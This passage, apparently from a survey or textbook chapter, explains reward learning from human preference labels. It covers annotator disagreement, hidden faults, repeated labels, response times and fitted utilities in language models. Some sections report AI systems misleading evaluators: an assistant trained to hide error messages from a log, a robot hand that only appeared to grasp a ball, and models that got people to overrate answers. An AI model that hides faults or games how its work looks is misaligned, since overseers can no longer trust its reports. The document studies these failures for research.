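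A perfect fit doesn't show that a shared utility produced the labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent draws from two separate sources. A developer can arrange this by having one program write good answers and another write bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first program's probability of writing it to the second's.

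With three or more responses, disagreement among annotators can make even a reward model's predictions wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of circular majorities, in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3. Score differences around a circle must add up to zero, but the log-odds here add up to 2.08. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

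Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from failing to tell responses apart, and the other from disagreements that no single score can express. A more detailed representation of the text reduces the first part but can expose more of the second. In their example, a model that can't distinguish the first response from the third has the same total loss as one that can. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a more detailed model could always assign the same scores as a less detailed one, so any increase in total loss beyond that level must come from how the scores were fitted or restricted, not from the disagreement alone.

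Predictions from pooled scores also depend on the mix of people staying the same. If the two groups in the 60/40 example became equally common, A would win 45% of the labels. A developer who had measured the groups separately could forecast this from the groups' new shares, but one who knew only the pooled score gap of 0.14 would still predict 53.6%.

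## Reward models when annotators judge from incomplete information

Annotators who all want the same thing can still mislead a reward model if they can't see everything that matters about a response. Suppose a user asks for a script to back up her files. Response A looks complete, but a hidden fault corrupts some of the copies, so it is worth −3. A sound script that looked the same would be worth 1. Response B backs up only her documents, which any reader can see, and is worth 0.2.

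The annotators can't run the scripts. They think a script that looks like A is 90% likely to be sound, so they value it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. That is 0.4 more than the alternative's 0.2, so with Bradley-Terry noise they choose A 60% of the time. Annotators who knew about the fault would value A at −3 and choose it only 4% of the time.

A reward model trained on these labels will score A about 0.4 above B, although A is actually 3.2 below B. With 100 labels, the estimated gap typically misses 0.4 by about 0.2, and with 10,000 labels, by about 0.02. More labels therefore only make the developer more confident in the wrong gap. She would get the same labels from annotators who knew about the fault and didn't much mind it, because choice frequencies don't separate tastes from beliefs.

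The annotators may have reasoned well. If 10% of scripts that look like A really are faulty, such scripts are worth 0.6 on average, and it is sensible to prefer them to B. But when the developer trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses, a script with a hidden fault scores as high as one without it, so nothing in the training keeps the faulty share at 10%. Once that share passes 20%, scripts that look like A are worth less than B on average, and the training has made false a belief that was accurate when the annotators formed it.

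### Random errors and shared errors

Some errors cancel out enough that the better response still gets the higher score. Suppose each annotator independently misjudges the gap between two responses by a random amount, with overestimates as likely as underestimates of the same size. If the true gap is 2, accurate annotators choose the better response 88% of the time. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the share drops to about 78%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.2. As with noise that varies between prompts, the developer can't compare gaps across pairs if some pairs are harder to judge than others.

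Hidden faults break the symmetry, because people miss real faults much more often than they imagine false ones. The table shows what happens to A if each annotator either finds the fault or believes the script is sound, compared with the original case, where they all hold the same belief.

| What annotators know about A | A's share of labels |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows about the fault | 4% |
| Each has a 29% chance of finding it | 50% |
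| Each has a 10% chance of finding it | 62% |
| Everyone thinks a fault is 10% likely | 60% |

The last two rows are nearly the same, and extra labels leave A ahead in both, but they call for different responses. If each annotator has an independent 10% chance of finding the fault, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 annotators has found it, and the developer could learn of it by asking for reasons as well as votes. If all annotators have the same evidence and the same belief, adding more of them provides no new information.

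*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a case of this kind from 2017, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Another viewer watching from the same angle could easily make the same mistake. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people into overrating answers and programs they lacked the time or competence to check.

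### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a developer cannot work out both what annotators want and what they get wrong from their behaviour alone, however much of it the developer studies. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, plus a "planner", which covers everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. Even if the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

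An annotator who always chooses A over B, for example, may want working backups and not know about the fault. She may instead want corrupted files and judge A correctly. Or she may want working backups, know about the fault, and reliably choose the option she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to dismiss silly ones, doesn't rule out the last two. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. In one very short description, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so she can never make a mistake. Neither is much longer than a description of her behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to generate the behaviour. A few extra symbols also turn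 any sensible explanation into one in which she wants the opposite and pursues the opposite of what she wants.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such reversals briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. Even if they are wrong about this, we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its reverse.

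People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, which we can't have learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a few of them might be enough for an AI system too. The Bradley-Terry loss already includes one, that annotators choose the better response more often than not, but it is false for the backup scripts. Other researchers have looked for assumptions that allow for false beliefs.

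### Judging how things will turn out

When an AI system acts over time, as a robot does, annotators usually compare two short clips of its behaviour. The standard model assumes that they judge each clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) think this is wrong, and give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the first clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash avoids the crash but gets scraped. If a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1, the rewards add up to 0 in the first clip and −1 in the second, so the standard model favours the first even though its car is about to crash.

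Knox and colleagues propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on. The first clip has a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second has −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, since a scrape was the best outcome left. The regret model favours the second clip, as most people would.

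Knox and colleagues also collected real preferences in a simple grid game, and regret predicted them better than summed rewards did. They prove that a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one can be identified from unlimited choices based on regret, but not always from choices based on summed rewards. However, the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues admit that this is less true of people with less expertise, and it is not true of the annotators who like script A.

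*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed rewards. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that this mistake is harmless if people understand how the environment works, but not if they have false beliefs about it. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. One person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to the treasure, so she prefers clips in which it heads left. A system that interprets her choices using the real layout, as if she knew it too, will infer that she values going left for its own sake.

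Marklund and Van Roy's alternative gives each clip the score

rewards in the clip + V(end)

Here V is the *annotator's* expectation of what happens next, which may be wrong. The system learns V and her reward function together, then keeps only the reward function. When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and her choices depend only on the rewards. Her choices between clips with different endings then show what she expects from each ending. If an annotator often picks chess clips in which the opponent loses a queen, the system would learn a high V for those positions and a reward function that assigns reward only to winning.

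Their theorem assumes that a reward function captures what the person wants overall, and that she chooses between clips as though she imagined how each would continue. If so, any reward function and V that fit all her choices contain the right goal. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. After about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, the system recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the method can work when people follow the assumed rule exactly, as the simulated people did, but it doesn't show that real people choose this way.

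For the backup scripts, the method could help if some clips ran until a user opened a corrupted file. The harm would then count toward the clip's reward, and the annotators' confidence in A would go into V, which the system discards. The method wouldn't help if the damage never appeared on the screen. Marklund and Van Roy leave that problem open.

### When part of the behaviour is hidden

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. They form a belief about the rest and, like the annotators who compared A with B, choose by expected value given that belief, with logistic noise. If the developer ignores the annotators' limited view and trains in the usual way, the resulting system maximises how good its behaviour looks to them.

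Lang and colleagues prove that when the system that looks best isn't the best, and the best system doesn't look equally good, the one that looks best must fail in at least one of two ways. People may overestimate it more than they would the best system, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. Or they may underestimate it less than the best system while it delivers less real value, which the paper calls *overjustification*. The proof uses the fact that how good a system looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A system that looks better than the best one while being worse must therefore have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

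They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In one example, the assistant can keep error messages out of the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no errors, training teaches the assistant to hide them. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message. If she is too suspicious and assumes the assistant skipped a step, training teaches it to produce a long log that she would rather not read.

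Now suppose the developer knows exactly what the annotators believe. Let s be the value of a sound script that looks like A, and f the value of a faulty one. With B's value fixed at 0.2, the labels reveal only that

0.9s + 0.1f = 0.6

The true values, s = 1 and f = −3, satisfy this equation. So do s = 0.6 and f = 0.6, which would mean that nobody minds the fault, and s = 0 and f = 6, which would make the fault desirable. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*. When it is zero, the labels determine every value up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

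A second script can remove the ambiguity if annotators trust it more or less than the first. If they think it is 50% likely to be sound and value it at −1, then 0.5s + 0.5f = −1, and the two equations give s = 1 and f = −3. But the developer also has to know the 50% figure. The table shows the value of f she infers if her estimate of this probability is off by three percentage points, for two possible second scripts.

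| Annotators' trust in the second script | Developer's estimate of it | Inferred value of a faulty script |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −3 |
| 50% | 53% | −3.3 |
| 85% | 85% | −3 |
| 85% | 88% | −8.4 |

Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The errors in the inferred values can still be many times larger than those in the assumed beliefs if annotators trust the two scripts almost equally, as the table shows.

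Lang and colleagues also ran their installation examples as small simulations with four settings. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because in theory the labels in that case were still ambiguous.

### Modelling what annotators noticed

Nobody forms a belief about every detail of a long computer session, although the 2024 model requires annotators to do so. Lang and Forré therefore suppose that people judge by a limited number of features, such as whether code is simple or has a security hole. A response's value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. An annotator rates the response using the same weights, but applies them to the features she believes it has.

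In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. She never thinks she is looking at a security hole, so her ratings carry no information about how much she dislikes security holes. The ratings even fit a reward function that favours them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a hole that she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the first hole.

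The same method would work for the backup scripts. If annotators rate an obviously faulty script at −3 and one they know is sound at 1, the fault must have a weight of −4. Their value for A fits this, since a 10% chance of a fault lowers it from 1 to 0.6. If the developer knows that A has the fault, she can correct its value to 1 − 4 = −3. In general, she can recover the right values if she knows which features matter, how strongly each response has them, and how strongly annotators believe it does. The annotators' beliefs must also vary enough, and in particular they must sometimes believe that they have seen each kind of fault.

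This requires a lot of knowledge, and a developer who already knows which scripts are faulty could simply tell the annotators. Lang and Forré suggest that she could instead use a capable AI model whose internal representation of a response reflects the fault, even if nobody has written that representation down as a list of features. A second version of the model would imitate what annotators notice. It might be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or a less capable copy from earlier in its training. The developer would find weights that reproduce the annotators' ratings when applied to the second version's representation, then apply the same weights to the first model's representation.

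The AI model's features can differ from the annotators', as long as a fixed linear formula translates them into the annotators' features, both for what is really there and for what annotators believe is there, and the ambiguity is zero. There is decent evidence that language models represent many human concepts roughly linearly. The imitation is less plausible, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. A model can write like a hurried evaluator while its internal representation still encodes the fault, and an early copy of the model may miss different things than people do. Their exact guarantee also assumes that annotators give numerical ratings. Comparisons leave an unknown constant, which can distort the result for the kind of representations that AI models have. They have not yet tested the proposal in experiments.

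*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the total error when a system infers rewards from people's preferences using an imperfect learned model of its environment. The imperfect model gives the system wrong beliefs about what it can't observe, and these beliefs distort the rewards it infers. The beliefs are the system's own, however, so the bound doesn't show how well anyone can model an annotator.

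### Better inspection or better interpretation

Giving annotators more time, or a tool that runs the scripts, avoids the need to guess what they believe. This doesn't have to work every time, because B overtakes A once 29% of annotators find the fault. But some faults are too hard for most annotators to find, and training on their labels would leave those faults in place.

Warning annotators that scripts may contain hidden faults takes less effort than inspection but is a poor substitute for it. If the warning lowers their trust from 90% to 70%, they will value A at −0.2 and prefer B. They will also prefer B to sound scripts that look like A, although these are worth five times as much as B. The developer would then reward conspicuous proof of quality, as in the example of the long installation log.

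Lang and colleagues mention two other possibilities. The developer could combine many cheap labels with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything. In the backup script example, she could use those few to estimate how often scripts that look like A are faulty, though she would have to repeat the check as training changed the scripts. Annotators could also question the AI system about what it did, if there were a reliable way to get accurate answers.

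A belief model is most justified where people can't inspect the work themselves, but it is also hardest to check there. Its errors can matter more than a few percentage points of trust. Suppose annotators like short scripts and knowingly accept that these skip some safety checks. If the developer models them as having overlooked the missing checks, she will "correct" a preference they actually hold. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that she can't discover this mistake from the labels without assuming something about the annotators.

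Whether the developer should correct a label at all depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence about facts, and annotators who have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what a system should do. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and assigning each the role that suits it. Whether a script corrupts files is a question of fact, so the developer can send the script to experts with testing tools and overrule anyone who gets it wrong. But annotators may have the authority to decide whether users should get short scripts or thorough ones, provided they know what the short ones leave out.

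The developer can test her belief model on a known fault by telling a random half of the annotators about it. If A's share is 60% among the uninformed annotators but about 4% among the informed ones, the uninformed annotators chose A because they didn't know about the fault. If the share stays near 60% among the informed annotators, the fault doesn't bother them much and she has no reason to correct their labels. Some annotators may reject A only because the disclosure suggests that they should, so she would do better to disclose harmless quirks in other scripts too. She can't run this test on faults that nobody has found, so she has to assume that annotators overlook them in much the same way as the known ones.

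## Where the variation in preference labels comes from

Preference datasets often contain labels from several annotators on the same pair, but rarely two labels on that pair from the same annotator. They therefore show how often annotators disagree with each other, but not how often an annotator would choose differently if asked again.

### What annotators disagree about

Researchers who combined labels from crowds long treated a dissenting label as a mistake. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, describe earlier methods that estimated each worker's accuracy and then inferred a single consensus. Their model gives each item a consensus utility and adjusts it for each user, based on a few tastes that users share to different degrees. Modelling personal tastes improved its predictions of the consensus too. The model still includes Thurstone's normally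 distributed noise, which they say allows for both labelling errors and changes in a user's choices over time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual labels in two datasets of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody saw more than a slight difference. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

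Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause of disagreement. A pair can be contested for several reasons, and the table lists the most common ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
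| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This is plausible for questions of style, as when one chatbot takes 356 words to say whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and another takes 53. But they inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators, and someone who chose the short answer may have skimmed the long one. Disagreements over unclear requests are also hard to count as differences in taste. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, and two annotators who want to please that user may disagree only because they guess differently about what he meant. Annotators may also disagree because only one of them noticed an error in a response.

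Reward models trained on these labels favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on the majority label alone would encourage this, because it treats a 3–1 vote the same as a 4–0 vote, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern even when they trained on every individual label. Their alternative model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, it identified the contested one 16 percentage points more often than standard models did.

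### Asking the same annotator again

Asking people about the same pair twice separates variation within a person from variation between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the other answers were reversals, this is the consistency we would expect from people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% reversals). People repeated 17 of the 29 preferences that were slight the first time, and 34 of the other 46. The paper therefore tests models only on strong preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the close calls, where Thurstone's model predicts that people will be inconsistent.

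The sample is small, and other tasks give different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were very stable, but annotators agreed only modestly with each other, especially about similarity of meaning. So for judgements of this kind, most of the variation seems to be between people. But these judgements were not preferences, and the stable differences may reflect different ideas of what counts as the same meaning rather than different tastes.

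Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeats in two existing datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model with a reward model.) In one dataset, 20% of 683 near-identical items received scores from the same person that differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

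Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given different scores to an identical item. They judged that the person had no real opinion to report in 25 of them, and in 14 had formed one on the spot, depending on what she happened to notice. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. These figures don't show how common each cause is among labels in general, because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency. The classification also relied heavily on the content of the item, so inconsistent ratings of a greeting always counted as a lack of opinion. A person may also have used the scale differently on different days, which can't happen when she only has to say which of two responses is better.

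A person with no opinion fits none of the three readings well, because she has neither a changing taste nor a fixed utility to misjudge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a random utility model can sensibly treat someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. But they object that the model can't distinguish that person from someone whose answers depend on wording or order, or from someone who has no preference at all.

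Such inconsistencies may not average out over many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. Such a filter would keep an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", even if the developer meant something else.

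### How many repeats are enough

Repeated labels can also help recover average utility when people want different things. In the earlier 60/40 example, A won most of the labels even though B was better on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many labels each person must give on the same pair.

Suppose someone chooses A in w of d repeats. The obvious estimate of her gain from A is the log-odds, ln(w/(d − w)), but this is infinite if she always chooses A. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods uses H(w) − H(d − w) instead, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) = 0. If she chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, this estimate is on average

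(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + … + (p^d − q^d)/d

With infinitely many terms, the sum equals ln(p/q), her gain under the Bradley-Terry model. Each repeat adds a term and so reduces the error. The table shows the average estimates for the 60/40 example.

| Labels per annotator | Majority's gain from A | Minority's gain from A | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | −0.96 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 1.63 | −2.18 | +0.10 |
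| 20 | 1.98 | −3.25 | −0.11 |
| Unlimited | 2 | −4 | −0.40 |

The average first favours B at 12 labels per annotator. It takes this many because about 80% of the minority would choose B all 12 times, and it takes many repeats to tell a strong preference from a very strong one.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility the developer wants to detect. So halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method caps each person's estimated gain at the largest possible value and averages the results, but it can need four times as many repeats when Δ halves. Its average comes out too low because chance can lower the estimate for someone whose true gain is at the cap but can't raise it.

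No method can do better than the logarithm, because with d labels per person a developer can learn only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, and two populations can match on all of these while differing on which response has the higher average utility. However, a randomised method can ask most people only once or twice and a few people more often. In one set of simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 labels per person on average.

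The theorem assumes that everyone chooses with Bradley-Terry noise of the same known size, that utilities have a fixed range, and that repeated answers are independent. People who remember their first answer will violate the independence assumption. Aiyer and Shao's experiments don't test this assumption because they use simulated choices, some of them based on real votes. Repeated answers are also hard to get. The public voting site LM Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and few of a user's votes would have been on the same pair.

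### Using the time an annotator takes

A developer can record how long each choice takes without asking any extra questions. Rearranging the earlier formula for the average time of a decision gives

(share choosing A − share choosing B) / average time = δ / b

where δ is again the drift towards A and b the amount of evidence needed for a choice. If b is the same for everyone, the ratio is proportional to the strength of preference. The next table shows why this helps. It sets the average time of an indifferent person at 10 seconds and measures the advantage of the better response in log-odds.

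| Advantage of the better response | Share choosing it | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 9.99 seconds |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 9.97 seconds |
| 4 | 98.2% | 4.8 seconds |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.5 seconds |

When the advantage is large, doubling it hardly changes the choices but halves the response time. When it is small, response times carry almost no information. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds, in theory and experiments, that response times help most when preferences are strong and do no harm when they are weak.

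The ratio works only for people who share the same preference. In the 60/40 example, applying it separately to the two groups recovers the gains of 2 and −4 exactly. Applying it to everyone together gives A an advantage of 0.22, although A is worse by 0.4 on average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that labels alone are not always enough to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, while labels with response times can be. But it assumes that there are several annotators of each kind and that annotators of the same kind share a reward function.

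An annotator comparing two long responses probably spends most of the time reading them, but the decision model leaves out reading time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) designs a training loss that keeps small errors in the estimated response times from biasing the learned reward. However, the loss doesn't correct for a decision model that treats slow reading as indifference.

### When a language model makes the choices

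A language model can answer the same question many times at little cost, and it doesn't remember its earlier answers unless the prompt includes them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to look for preferences in the models themselves. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers gave a model each prompt ten times. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

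They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

This is Case III of Thurstone's law. If an outcome has a large variance, the model chooses it less consistently than the means alone would predict.

The formula fitted larger models' choices better. These models also had fewer circular preferences, with a rate below 1% for the largest. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent values as they grow, some of them disturbing. For example, they calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

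*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether such utilities affect how a model acts. Its fitted utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 cases. The experimenters then asked models to write a competition entry and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The paper reports a gap between utility and behaviour, so a good fit to a model's stated choices is not enough to show that the model will work harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

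### What the variance means for a language model

Some of the variation comes from the temperature, a setting that the experimenter controls. A language model computes a probability for each possible answer, the software draws one answer at random, and the temperature determines how random the draw is. Suppose a model answers "A" 76% of the time at temperature 1, the setting that Mazeika and colleagues mostly used. It would answer "A" 91% of the time at temperature 0.5, 64% of the time at 2, and always at 0. The network's calculation is the same in every case, so it makes little sense to call this part of the variation a changing taste or a mistake.

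Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, and that correlations were also high when they changed the language, the phrasing or the labels of the options. These checks support the overall ranking. They are weaker evidence about close pairs, because a list that includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes will produce a high correlation even if many neighbouring outcomes swap ranks. They also test only the means, so they don't show what the variances represent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses their method, sets every variance to 1, so any inconsistency has to appear as smaller gaps between the means.

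The order of the options also affects the labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in either order, and it chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the model expresses indifference in a forced choice by answering "A" in both orders. Pooling the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved the fitted utilities' predictions of held-out choices for many models.

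A constant bias towards the first option would produce the same results. Suppose that being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. The model would pick the first of two equally good options 95% of the time, but it would pick a much better option in either order. If x were better by only 1, it would win 98% of the time when listed first and 12% when listed second. Pooling the two orders gives 55%, which looks close to indifference, but x would win 73% of the time without the bias. Averaging the two log-odds instead, 4 and −2, gives the correct advantage of 1. The same problem arises when a developer uses a language model to label responses for a reward model. Asking in both orders stops the bias from favouring either response, but pooling the answers can still make real differences look too small.

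Some models don't seem to compare the options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose the option listed first, while GPT-4o showed little or no systematic bias. Pooling Llama's choices from both orders of each pair would make it look indifferent between the options in every pair, whether or not it had understood the question.

Indifference is easier to detect when a model is allowed to express it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. When asked for their preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Experiments often force people to choose too, and a random utility model handles an indifferent chooser correctly if she picks each option half the time. But "it depends" may mean that the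 question leaves out something important. If a model answers "it depends" when it can, but picks x nine times out of ten when it must choose, the fitted utilities will show a clear preference that holds only for the circumstances the model assumed.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a language model has a single ranking. They asked seven models to compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose each item had one score plus independent noise of the same form. Then if x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The models' choices violated this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order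 stayed the same.

This result doesn't by itself rule out the formula Mazeika and colleagues used, which lets the noise differ between outcomes. For example, with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, x beats y 92% of the time and y beats z 63% of the time, but x beats z only 74% of the time. However, the formula can't produce circular majorities, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report a circular majority in GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues found very few circular majorities in the largest models they tested, so the problem may depend on the model and the questions.

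Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent rankings, and that the one it uses can change from answer to answer. This predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It is still a random utility model in the broad sense, because the ranking can vary between answers as it does between customers choosing drinks at a café. The number of rankings varied widely. On the accident dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B had one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of nearly five. Correlated noise could produce similar patterns, and Chawla and colleagues have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

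They interpret several rankings of the people in the accident dilemmas as a plurality of values. But most of the models also had several rankings of cities by population, where there is a correct answer. Denver is the 19th largest American city. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common one. The choices have the same structure in both tasks, and we can call the variation confusion in the city task only because we know the correct ranking.
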